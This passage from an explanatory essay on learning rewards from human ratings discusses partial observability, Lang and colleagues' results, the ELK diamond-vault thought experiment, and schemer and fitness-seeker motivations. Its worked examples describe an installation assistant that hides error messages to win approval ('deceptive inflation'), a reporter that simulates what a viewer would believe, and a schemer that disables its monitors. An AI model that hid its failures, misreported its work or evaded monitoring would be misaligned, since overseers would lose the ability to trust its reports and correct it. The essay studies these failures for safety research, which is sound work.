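The rater then chooses between observations Boltzmann-rationally, with approval in place of the return. The earlier proof therefore still applies, and unlimited comparisons determine approval up to an added constant. If each course of events always produces the same observation, a program that assumes the rater saw everything will learn approval and treat it as the return. As with the raters who were partial to some journeys, new ratings won't reveal the mistake. Lang and colleagues accept that real people aren't Boltzmann-rational, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad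 in practice.

### A log with a missing line

In their main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a few characters to its command that discard error messages, so that the log still shows a successful installation but not a failed one. Suppose the user dislikes hidden failures a little more than visible ones, so that a hidden failure subtracts 6.

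If only the drivers appear in the log, either the assistant stopped after installing them, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the errors. Suppose the rater gives the hidden failure a probability of 0.2.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | Goodness | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped | Drivers only | 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2 |
| CUDA failed, errors hidden | Drivers only | 1 − 6 = −5 | −0.2 |
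| CUDA failed, errors visible | Drivers and an error | 1 − 5 = −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The hidden failure is worse than the visible one, but the rater approves of it more. If CUDA installs successfully nine times out of ten, the expected values are:

| Policy | Expected true return | Expected approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −0.2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−4) = 9.5 | 9.5 |
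| Try CUDA and hide errors | 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−5) = 9.4 | 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 9.88 |

An assistant trained on these ratings learns to hide its errors. The rater overestimates this policy's return by 0.48 on average, which is the chance of a failure (0.1) times the probability the rater gives to the innocent explanation (0.8) times the difference in return between the two explanations (6).

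If h is the probability the rater gives to a missing line meaning a hidden failure, then a hidden failure gets an approval of 1 − 6h. This is higher than the visible failure's −4 whenever h is below 5/6, so the assistant learns to log its errors only if the rater's suspicion is above about 83%. When a hidden failure is worse than a visible one by r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).

Extra dislike of hidden failures counts only in proportion to the suspicion, so it helps less than you might expect. At a suspicion of 0.2, the assistant hides its errors for any r below 20. This lowers the user's true return by only 0.1 when r = 1, but by 1.9 when r = 19. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on simulated ratings, with a success rate of 50%, and found that the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

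In this calculation, the rater always assigns a probability of 0.2 that a log without a line about CUDA comes from a hidden failure. But once the assistant has learned to hide errors, every such log comes from a hidden failure, and a rater who noticed this would raise that probability. Lang and colleagues show that approval would match the true return on average if the rater knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic, since such a rater could work out how well the policy does without looking at any logs.

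### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a course of events is the amount by which its approval exceeds its goodness, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which goodness exceeds approval, again with a minimum of zero. Lang and colleagues average both errors over everything a policy might lead to, and define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

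- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher expected approval.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower expected true return.

Hiding the installation errors is deceptive inflation compared with logging them. The definition requires only that training favour behaviour that leads the rater to overestimate the result. The assistant doesn't have to intend anything or represent what the rater believes.

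*Suppose each course of events always produces the same observation. If one policy is best for goodness but not for approval, and another is best for approval but not for goodness, then the policy that is best for approval shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the policy that is best for goodness.*

For every policy,

expected approval = expected true return + overestimation − underestimation.

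The policy that maximizes approval has higher approval than the other policy but a lower true return. This can happen only if raters overestimate its return more or underestimate it less. Greater overestimation combined with higher approval is called deceptive inflation, while less underestimation combined with a lower true return is called overjustification.

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can lower the return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting with their supervisor going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. In the installation example, suppose CUDA succeeds only one time in ten and the rater's suspicion is 0.9. The assistant ought to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But the suspicious rater gives that log an approval of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors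 visible has an expected return and approval of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so the assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

Making the rater more trusting doesn't solve this, because the assistant then hides its errors. If CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but no level of suspicion in the rater leads the assistant to stop. If the assistant tries CUDA and hides any errors, the rater sees either a success or the same log as if it had stopped, so its expected approval is always higher than for stopping.

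In another example, the assistant installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. Installing Python is worth 1 and installing NumPy is worth 5. The NumPy attempt succeeds half the time, and a failure subtracts 1. The best policy is to try quietly, for an expected return of 3. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, the assistant learns not to try, because the rater then gives the log an approval of 5.5 even though the job is worth only 1. If the rater is only 10% sure, the assistant learns to switch on detailed output, which proves that NumPy is installed but is something the rater would rather not read.

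The theorem gives no limit on how much true return is lost. Lang and colleagues show that the theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

### If the developers know what raters believe

The program's mistake so far was avoidable, because the program was built on the assumption that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues next suppose that the program is given B and fits the correct formula.

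*If B and β are known, unlimited comparisons of observations fix the return function G up to an added constant and any function that lies in both ker B and im Γ.*

The kernel of B, ker B, contains every function that averages to zero under each of the rater's beliefs. The image im Γ contains every return function that some reward function can produce. Choices between observations reveal only BG, so adding a function from ker B to G doesn't change the rater's choices. But if no reward function could produce the sum, we can rule it out. That leaves the functions in both ker B and im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity.

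For a small case, suppose a nurse receives a sealed tray from the porter and can't tell whether the samples inside are intact. From experience, she gives this a probability of 0.8. She can also see when no tray arrives, which is worth 0. If intact samples are worth 1 and spoiled ones 0, her approval of a sealed tray is 0.8, so with β = 1 she prefers it to no tray 69% of the time. Other values lead to exactly the same choices:

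| Intact samples | Spoiled samples | Approval of a sealed tray (belief 0.8) | Approval of a dented tray (belief 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |

Adding 1 to the value of intact samples and subtracting 4 from the value of spoiled ones changes her approval by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so this change belongs to ker B. This ambiguity is harmful because a robot with the values in the last row would spoil the samples on purpose. Potential shaping, by contrast, never changes which policy is best.

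The last column shows how a second view can help. Suppose trays sometimes arrive with a dent, and the nurse then thinks the samples are as likely to be spoiled as intact. Her approval of a dented tray is different in each row, so it reveals which row is correct. The two views give two equations,

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5,

and the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. Neither view shows her what is in the tray, but the pair is enough because she interprets them differently and the program knows how.

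When two courses of events always produce the same log, B has fewer rows than columns, so ker B always contains nonzero vectors. Only the requirement that the returns come from some reward function can then remove the ambiguity. This happens in the NumPy example, where the rewards of individual steps add up to the return. Doing nothing has a return of 0 and trying NumPy straight away, which fails visibly, has a return of −1, so replacing an idle step with a failure lowers the return by 1. Installing Python and then failing visibly has a return of 0, so installing Python and then stopping must have a return of 1. If the rater gives a quiet success a probability of 0.1, the ambiguous log has an approval of 1.5. Solving 0.9 × 1 + 0.1x = 1.5 gives x = 6, the correct return for installing both packages.

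In the CUDA example, by contrast, even an exact model of the rater's beliefs does not determine the rewards. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both, but rewards of 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off have the same average, so they fit the rater's feedback equally well. If the program inferred these false rewards, then with a 90% success rate the expected return would be 0.5 for logging errors and 18.4 for hiding them, so the assistant would hide its errors.

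The ratings don't rule these values out, though a bias toward simpler rewards might, as with the porter who enjoyed slipping. Lang and colleagues give another example in which some of the return functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than maximising approval does.

Lang and colleagues also tested the correction with simulated raters, in two settings of each installation example. Standard fitting failed to find the best policy in all four settings. Fitting with the known belief matrix found it in three, but they attribute one success to luck, because the ambiguity in that setting also allowed a wrong answer. In the fourth setting, the assistant still hid its errors. Each experiment had only 28 pairs of distinct trajectories to compare, so the results show that the correction can work but do not show whether it would work for a language model.

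In practice, developers could only estimate B. Lang and colleagues prove that this is tolerable if the true B leaves no ambiguity. For sufficiently small errors in B,

error in G ≤ (error in B) × (size of G) × Q,

where Q depends on how well the rater's beliefs separate the possible return functions. The nurse's tray shows why Q matters. If the program thinks her belief about a sealed tray is 0.78 instead of 0.8, it infers values of about 1.04 and −0.04, which are close to the correct 1 and 0. Now suppose a dent hardly worries her, so that her belief about a dented tray is 0.79. The same error of two percentage points leads to values of 0.58 for intact samples and 1.58 for spoiled ones, which is the wrong order. An error this large falls outside the theorem, because "sufficiently small" means something much smaller when the two views are nearly alike.

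### If they have to learn the beliefs as well

If B is unknown, the program can't interpret the nurse's approval of 0.8. She might believe with probability 0.8 that the samples are intact and value intact samples at 1, or believe it with probability 0.4 and value them at 2, with spoiled samples worth 0 in both cases. The dented tray no longer helps, because her approval of 0.5 fits a belief of 0.5 and a value of 1, but also a belief of 0.25 and a value of 2. Her approvals even fit someone who values only spoiled samples, at 2, and believes the samples are spoiled with probability 0.4 when the tray is sealed and 0.25 when it is dented.

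Economists have known a version of this problem for decades. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and we try to infer this from the bets she accepts. But money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. If an extra euro would then be worth three times as much to her, she weighs a euro paid on his recovery against one paid otherwise as 0.1 × 3 to 0.9 × 1, or one to three. Someone who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she gave him a 25% chance.

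*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, states the general result for two possible states of the world. We can assign the person any probability strictly between zero and one, and some set of utilities will make it fit all their choices. The result depends on letting the value of money vary with the state. Economists often assume that it doesn't vary, because then the choices do identify the belief. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

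How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred belief will be used. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that an insurer who only wants to predict the woman's choices can assume whatever is convenient, because all the rival models make the same predictions. But a program meant to correct a rater's mistakes has to identify which part of the approval comes from the rater's beliefs.

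A rater's judgments reveal less than a gambler's bets do. An economist can vary how much a bet pays in each state and so measure the gambler's probability multiplied by value for each state separately, up to a common scale. A rater who judges a log reveals only the sum of these products over everything that might have happened.

Tsakas also proposes separating the two by asking about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and the woman knows that he has a 50% chance of having received a placebo. She thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. We ask her to bet on whether he received the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. Once she knows whether he recovers, she doesn't care which pill he took, so her bets reveal her real probabilities, 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't.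 For these to average 50%, she must give him a 20% chance of recovering overall. We can then calculate the belief we wanted, which is that his chance of recovering with the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 10%.

The method still needs an assumption that nobody can test from her choices, but it is easier to accept than the one it replaces. A contractor who rates other people's installations probably has so little at stake that an ordinary bet would reveal their suspicion about a missing line. The harder problem is the size of B, which has a column for every possible course of events. Nobody could elicit that many probabilities, and raters don't form them anyway. Lang and colleagues recognise this and suggest modelling what raters believe about the features that matter to them.

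### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this suggestion. Each course of events s has some amount λᵢ(s) of each feature i, such as how simple a piece of code is. The rater sees o and believes that the amount is εᵢ(o). If Rᵢ is how much the rater values the feature, then

goodness = Σ λᵢ(s)Rᵢ and approval = Σ εᵢ(o)Rᵢ.

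The program is given λ and ε and has to infer R. For simplicity, Lang and Forré mostly assume that raters can report their approval as a number.

One of their examples involves code with security vulnerabilities. Suppose a rater gives a valid program a score of 3 without noticing that it contains a vulnerability. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any program, the value of a vulnerability is multiplied by zero in every score, so −10 fits the scores as well as +10. An assistant trained with +10 would add vulnerabilities deliberately. But if the rater also sees an otherwise identical program, notices the vulnerability and gives a score of −7, the difference between the two scores shows that a vulnerability is worth −10. The first score can then be corrected from 3 to −7, so the rater's mistake no longer does any harm.

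Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about goodness. This holds whenever the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features the rater infers from some of the observations. Prior knowledge about the values can also make up for missing observations. In an example about stories for children, they assume that each child likes scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons. The program can then infer what a child thinks of scariness without showing them a scary story.

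The theory moves some of the difficulty into the assumption that the program knows λ. Lang and Forré point out an extreme case with only one feature, "goodness", where λ is the true return and ε is how good the rater thinks the result is. This model fits any rater, but it is useless because we would have to know goodness already to specify it. A useful model needs features that are easier to recognise than goodness. A vulnerability may be such a feature, since a program could find one by running an attack, but it is less clear what the features of good legal advice would be.

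Developers who don't know the rater's exact features can use a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of goodness and approval that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, any values that fit the feedback give the right return function. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers, so adding features to be safe can introduce ambiguity.

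Lang and Forré illustrate this with a simulated hand that must press a button on a two-by-two grid while a rater watches from below and can't see how high anything is. The rater values a scene the same when it is mirrored or rotated. A model that treats every position as a separate feature covers the rater's model, but leaves open whether one position is worth more than its mirror image. Assuming that mirror images and rotations have equal value removes this ambiguity.

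For realistic tasks, they suggest taking the features from inside a large AI model. The activity of the model's internal units as it reads the full record would serve as λ, and the activity of a modified copy that reads only what the rater saw would serve as ε. Developers would find the values that best predict the ratings from the copy's features, then apply those values to the original's features. This relies on evidence that such models represent many human concepts linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of the activities can recover them.

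The copy has to miss whatever the rater misses, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest prompting the copy to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of the model. But a model that imitates a person's answers may not imitate that person's beliefs internally. Lang and Forré cite research in which a model's internal activity indicated that a statement was false even while the model's output presented it as true. If the copy detected a vulnerability that the rater had missed, the fitting procedure would treat the rater's approval as evidence that vulnerabilities are acceptable.

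Lang and Forré report no experiments and list several gaps in their theory. The theory assumes that goodness is a weighted sum of features and that the learned return function can read the entire record, which may be impossible for very complex tasks. It does not yet include a theorem like the earlier one about small errors in B, so there is no guarantee for a model that only nearly covers the rater's model. If raters give comparisons instead of numerical scores, their feedback determines approval only up to a constant. When the features come from an AI model, that constant can become an error that varies from one course of events to another.

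## Whether feedback could ever single out goodness over approval

Developers who know what raters believe can sometimes work backwards from approval to goodness. It would be convenient if ratings alone were enough for this, but a short argument suggests that they never are:

1. Every label records a rater's judgement.
2. A function that predicts the rater's judgements therefore fits every label.
3. A function for goodness fits every label only if raters make no mistakes in the data, or if the function comes with a model of their mistakes.
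4. "Approval, reported faithfully" and "goodness, judged with errors" then predict the same labels.
5. So labels alone never single out goodness.

The nurse may give a sealed tray an approval of 0.8 because she has doubts about the samples inside, as before, or because she values a sealed tray at 0.8 whatever is in it and makes no mistakes. Both accounts give the same probability to every choice she makes, however many trays she compares.

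By the same reasoning, labels alone never single out approval over goodness either. Something other than the labels has to determine which of the two is singled out, but this reasoning doesn't establish what it will be.

"Approval, reported faithfully" closely resembles one of the degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed, the perfect planner who values whatever they do. When the behaviour is labelling, R_π rewards the rater for picking whichever answer they pick. Their theorem is about behaviour in general, and applying it to ratings is an inference. The match isn't exact, because R_π rewards acts of labelling, whereas a reward model scores answers. A rater who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has an R_π, but no set of scores for x, y and z reproduces those choices.

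Where scores do exist, the result about simplicity seems to carry over. Any program that computes goodness and then applies the rater's errors has computed approval, and a few more lines can relabel its output as what the rater values. The approval account is therefore at most a few lines longer than the goodness account, and it could be much shorter. Anyone who hopes simplicity will single out goodness needs a reason to think that a difference of a few lines will be enough.

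### Clean data, patterned mistakes and known mistakes

Suppose developers keep only questions that raters can answer reliably, so that the data contain no mistakes. Approval and goodness then agree on every training example, and both fit perfectly without a model of rater errors. The data no longer favour approval, but they do not favour goodness either, so which one the program learns depends on its other tendencies, such as a preference for short or fast functions.

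The situation is worse if raters make mistakes and the program fits their labels directly. Take the earlier thousand comparisons, with thirty mistakes that all favour fluent answers. A function for goodness has to treat these labels as random slips. It does best by assuming a slip rate of 3%, for a total penalty of

970 × log₂(1/0.97) + 30 × log₂(1/0.03) ≈ 194 bits.

A function for approval predicts all thousand labels and receives no penalty. If the program also adds a one-bit penalty for each bit of a function's description, it will still choose the function for goodness if that function's description is more than 194 bits shorter. With 100,000 comparisons and the same share of mistakes, the description would have to be about 19,400 bits shorter. The length of a description doesn't grow with the data, so more feedback of this kind eventually favours approval. Mistakes without a pattern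 wouldn't have this effect, because neither function could predict them.

Feedback can single out goodness if developers have good independent evidence about the evaluators' mistakes. Lang and Forré discuss an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback. A program that fits this feedback directly will reward hovering in front of the ball. If developers know what the viewers believed, they can count the feedback as approval of grasping. As with the unnoticed security vulnerability, they also need some clips in which viewers can see the gap between hand and ball. If the clips vary enough in this way, Lang and colleagues' theorem about known beliefs guarantees that the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

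Developers could ask the viewers whether the hand was holding the ball, then compare their answers with the simulator's record of where everything was. This would measure how often each camera angle misleads people. The ratings don't contain this information, so ratings alone still can't single out goodness, but ratings combined with measured mistakes can.

This works because the viewers are mistaken about a fact. Testing raters' factual beliefs wouldn't help if they still preferred fluent answers after learning that those answers were wrong.

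### A vault, a camera and two reporters

The problem is harder when an AI system has information that the people judging it lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and outputs the footage the plan would lead to. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

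One plan stops the thief, while another lets him leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. People would rate the footage from both plans equally highly. But the predictor must somehow represent the picture to predict the second plan's footage correctly. Developers could therefore add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in the others.

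Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* looks only at the plan and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

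| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| Thief takes it and puts up a picture | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only situations like those in the top two rows, the reporters do equally well. If a few situations like the last one are included with the wrong label, the simulator does better. A system that chose plans using the simulator's answers would have the same incentive to fool the camera as before.

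Accurate labels reward the translator and the simulator equally, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for another property by which training could favour the translator. One obvious candidate is simplicity, which favours the translator if its dictionary from the predictor's terms to ours is shorter than the simulator's complete model of how people reason. The dictionary gets longer as the predictor's terms become less like ours, but the model of human reasoning doesn't.

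They make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and explain what they see in terms of a few kinds of moving object. Each kind of object is a pattern of cells. The translator has to store every pattern cell by cell, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter.

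They think a penalty on computing time is more promising. The translator can reuse work the predictor has done, while the simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion. But the penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough that the simulator's reasoning takes a lot of computing time.

Another idea is to favour reporters that can answer before the predictor has finished working out the footage. The theft happens before the footage shows its aftermath, so the translator should be able to answer sooner. But a careful thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once he has tampered, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still uncertain. A reporter trained to answer early could do well by saying "safe" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that viewers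 will believe it is.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could also earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a viewer would consider.

These are all worst-case objections. Under the report's rules, a method fails if it would go wrong for any predictor that training might conceivably produce, however unlikely. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce the translator, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. Their examples show that correct labels don't guarantee a translator, but not how often training would produce a simulator.

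### Looking for evidence that breaks the tie

The argument at the start of this section holds only if every label is a rater's unaided judgement. Developers could instead check some outcomes directly, by running the code, looking up the president or opening the vault. When a check contradicts the rater, approval and goodness make different predictions.

Suppose developers carefully check a random hundred of the thousand comparisons that contain thirty patterned mistakes. They have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake and will find three on average. If they find three, correct those labels and mix them back in, the other 27 mistakes still favour approval. Recording which labels they checked and comparing each rater's answer with the result is more useful. A larger audit might show that wrong answers win mainly when they are long and confident, which would give developers a rater model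 based on something other than the ratings.

To apply that model to answers nobody can check, developers have to assume that raters make the same kinds of mistakes on them. That assumption is doubtful in the cases that matter most. A rater who is occasionally misled by a confident tone on questions about presidents may rely on tone almost completely when judging a proof.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest another way to label cases that fool observers, which is to have someone try to tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses. The attacker thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no problem, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The attacker's label is correct, but a model that simulates the observer would label the case incorrectly.

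More generally, developers can compare raters who have different information. If an engineer who reads every command dislikes an installation that a user liked, the two may have different values. Developers can rule this out on average by randomly assigning what each rater sees. In the earlier CUDA example, raters who see only the log give a hidden failure an approval of −0.2, while raters who know about the failure would give it −5. If those raters were assigned at random, the average difference of 4.8 must come from what they saw, not their values.

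To conclude that the better-informed group is closer to goodness, we still have to assume that the extra information improves judgement. That is easy to accept for a record of what the assistant did, but less obvious for information such as an essay author's name, which might make a rater's judgement worse by the rater's own standard.

Using a person's later corrections to their own scores avoids the problem of comparing different people. If the nurse opens a tray, finds spoiled samples and lowers her score, she herself has judged the earlier score to be a mistake. But people also change their minds because their values have changed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. If we treated every later judgement as a correction, we would have to conclude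 that the advertisement had benefited this person.

The three researchers tentatively suggest considering all the other advertisements the person could have watched. The person had no strong preference among the advertisements beforehand, and would have found the paperclips pointless after watching almost any other. That makes the actual outcome unusual, which is a sign of manipulation even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. This approach requires predicting many futures that never happen, and the researchers aren't sure an AI system could do that.

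Developers can also combine sources of feedback that have different biases. People often give more weight to the present in what they do than in what they approve of. The dieter, for example, may behave as if a slice of cake were worth 3 to him but rate eating it −2. The difference shows that at least one source is biased, which neither would have shown alone. It doesn't show whether the cake is worth 3, −2 or something in between. Averaging more sources helps if their biases are independent, but any bias they all share remains in the average.

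### Checks on checks

A sceptic can reply that each of these remedies only replaces one person's approval with another's. Someone has to look inside the vault, and someone has to decide that the engineer's view counts for more than the user's. If developers train on the better judgements, the program can learn to predict those instead.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu show how persistent this problem is. A simulator that reproduces the observer's judgement fails on the attacker's labels, but one that makes the best possible use of human concepts gets them right because it considers all hundred weaknesses. AI assistants could teach people about weaknesses nobody had thought of, and the program could then simulate people with that training. Such a simulator would still miss an attack that relied on something the assistants hadn't managed to explain. Producing an explanation that people can follow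 may also take far more computing power than training the predictor did.

They extend the idea by imagining that people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, this model doesn't include diamonds or thieves, and people who used it would no longer know how to answer their original question.

Some of this scepticism applies to all knowledge. Every temperature reading also reaches us through someone's judgement, but we don't conclude that thermometers measure opinion. A scale gives different readings for a real diamond and a photograph of one, regardless of what anyone wants. We can check the scale against other scales, and the person reading it can report the number without judging whether it is good. For factual mistakes, the regress is therefore no worse than in the rest of science. It is more serious when people disagree about how good or bad the facts are,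 because we have no instrument to measure that.

The other reply is that developers can stop checking once the remaining ambiguity wouldn't change what the system does. When that happens depends on how hard the system searches for approval. Suppose one plan in a million fools the best available check. A system that picks at random from the plans that pass will almost never choose one of these, but a system that compares ten million plans will come across about ten. If a faked result can look even slightly better than the best real one, the second system will choose the fake, even though such plans can be too rare to show up in an audit.

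Other ambiguities are harmless. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want correct answers only to questions that would have a clear answer for anyone who understood what had happened. If an AI system assembled a strawberry atom by atom, it might be unclear whether the result was really a strawberry, and they would accept either answer from the reporter. They think this narrow kind of honesty might be enough for safety, because people could work out most hard questions about value later, provided that AI systems kept them safe in the meantime. If it ever became unclear whether people were alive and well, something would already have gone wrong. The difference between a translator and a simulator still matters by this standard, because whether a diamond has been stolen is a question with a clear answer.

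### What a rater approves of, what they value and what is right

So far, goodness has meant how good the outcome is by the rater's own standard, but that standard could itself be wrong. Suppose an insurance company trains a chatbot to write letters to customers, and its raters prefer letters that persuade people to drop valid claims. One letter looks convincing but contains a legal error that will get the company sued. The rater misses the error and approves the letter, even though it is bad by the rater's own considered values. A second letter contains no errors and persuades a widow to give up money the company owes her. The rater approves of it and would still approve after learning every fact and thinking about it for a month, but is arguably doing something wrong.

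The theorems about hidden information concern the first letter. With a good model of what the rater overlooked, a program could learn that the company's standard counts against that letter. The same program would learn to write the second letter very well. Inferring a rater's values does not make them good, and a program that inferred them perfectly would serve a cruel person as faithfully as a kind one.

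It is harder to tell whether a preference for fluent answers is part of a rater's considered values. We could show raters cases in which fluency misled them and ask whether they still want it to count. Many would probably say no for a question about drug doses and yes for a wedding speech. But asking them to reconsider assumes that their judgement after reflection has more authority than their judgement before it. There is a strong case for that assumption, but it doesn't come from their original ratings.

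### If goodness is a kind of approval

Some philosophers would reject the contrast between goodness and approval. Roderick Firth (1952), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine what everyone involved goes through, has no personal stake or special attachments, and is consistent. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, offered a less demanding ideal. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had imagined it as fully as possible, and that to value something is to want to desire it.

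On either view, the labels still fit both accounts equally well. Raters give their approval under actual conditions, and a program that predicts their labels may not predict what the same people would say with more knowledge or imagination. The rival account now explains the labels as ideal approval distorted by circumstances, rather than as goodness judged with errors, but it still needs a model of the distortion.

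But if goodness is defined as what people would approve of under ideal conditions, we no longer need a separate argument that the scores of raters who can see more bear on goodness, as long as seeing more brings those raters closer to the ideal. The regress also loses some of its force, because the fact that a check ends in somebody's approval is no longer an objection to it. We would still need to know whether judgements converge as people become better informed, and whether they would converge on the same answer if people learned the facts in a different order.

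Which gap closes also depends on the ideal we choose. The insurance company's rater could know everything about the widow's life and still approve of the letter, so an ideal that adds only information would capture no more than the rater's considered values. Firth's ideal observer has no stake in the company's profits and might well object to the letter. Firth needed all ideal observers to react alike because he wanted a single standard for everyone. Lewis allowed that different people might be disposed to value different things even under ideal conditions. If they are, there may be no single ideal approval for a program trained on many raters to learn.

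Christiano, Cotra and Xu sketch a procedure that resembles idealised approval. A person considers versions of themselves that might exist tomorrow and picks the one whose judgement they would trust most. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI system then tries to do what it predicts the last person in the chain would want. Nobody in the chain has to evaluate the distant future until they are wise enough to do it.

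Small errors could add up. If each handover had a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a chain of a hundred would avoid trouble only 37% of the time. The three researchers reply that people already take this risk, since everyone's values pass through a long series of ordinary days. They also want someone outside a possible future to judge it, so that an AI system can't earn a better evaluation by making the people in that future easy to please.

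The procedure still requires a view about which conditions improve someone's judgement. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give the example of people who reason well in normal air but slowly lose their minds in any other mixture of gases. The remedy for the paperclip advertisement was to distrust a conclusion that people would reach in only a few of the possible worlds. Here, that would mean distrusting the conclusions of sane people, because most of the possible mixtures would drive people mad. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would therefore give more weight to conditions like those that humans are adapted to. That seems sensible, but no amount of feedback could have established it, because people who had lost their minds might approve of their own conclusions just as firmly.

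## How far theorems about inference apply to trained networks

The theorems in the earlier sections are about what an observer can learn about a person. They don't directly address what a network trained on ratings will pursue, which developers also want to know. One could argue by analogy that many aims would lead a network to score well in training, just as many reward functions fit everything a person does, and that training therefore doesn't settle which of these aims the network acquires, however long it goes on.

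*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to a December 2025 post about predicting AI motivations, reaches a similar conclusion without using the theorems. It describes three kinds of motivation that would all produce the highest-scoring behaviour in training. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A *schemer* wants to get through training so it can gain power to pursue some other long-term goal. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims that happen to score well, such as flattering users or hard-coding the expected answers to software tests. In deployment, a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, but a kludge probably wouldn't manage such an unfamiliar strategy because training fitted its aims to familiar tasks.

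The theorems don't prove this conclusion, because a network in training differs from a person under observation. Most of the differences weaken the analogy, but one makes the worry more serious.

### Helping a person and predicting a network

In the theorems, the person already has a reward function and the observer tries to find it. In training, developers supply the rewards, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. If the rewards don't determine a response, other influences do, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. Theorems about what the data rule out don't cover these influences.

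Developers who try to work out what a trained network is pursuing are in the same position as the porter's observer. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour applies directly to the network, because their proof works for any policy, whoever or whatever follows it.

Unidentifiability matters less for a network than for a person. We often want to help a person, which requires knowing what they value, but developers mostly want to predict what a network will do. A network with the goal of helping people would behave exactly like one with the goal of harming them that always chose the least effective way to do it, so the two would be equally safe to use.

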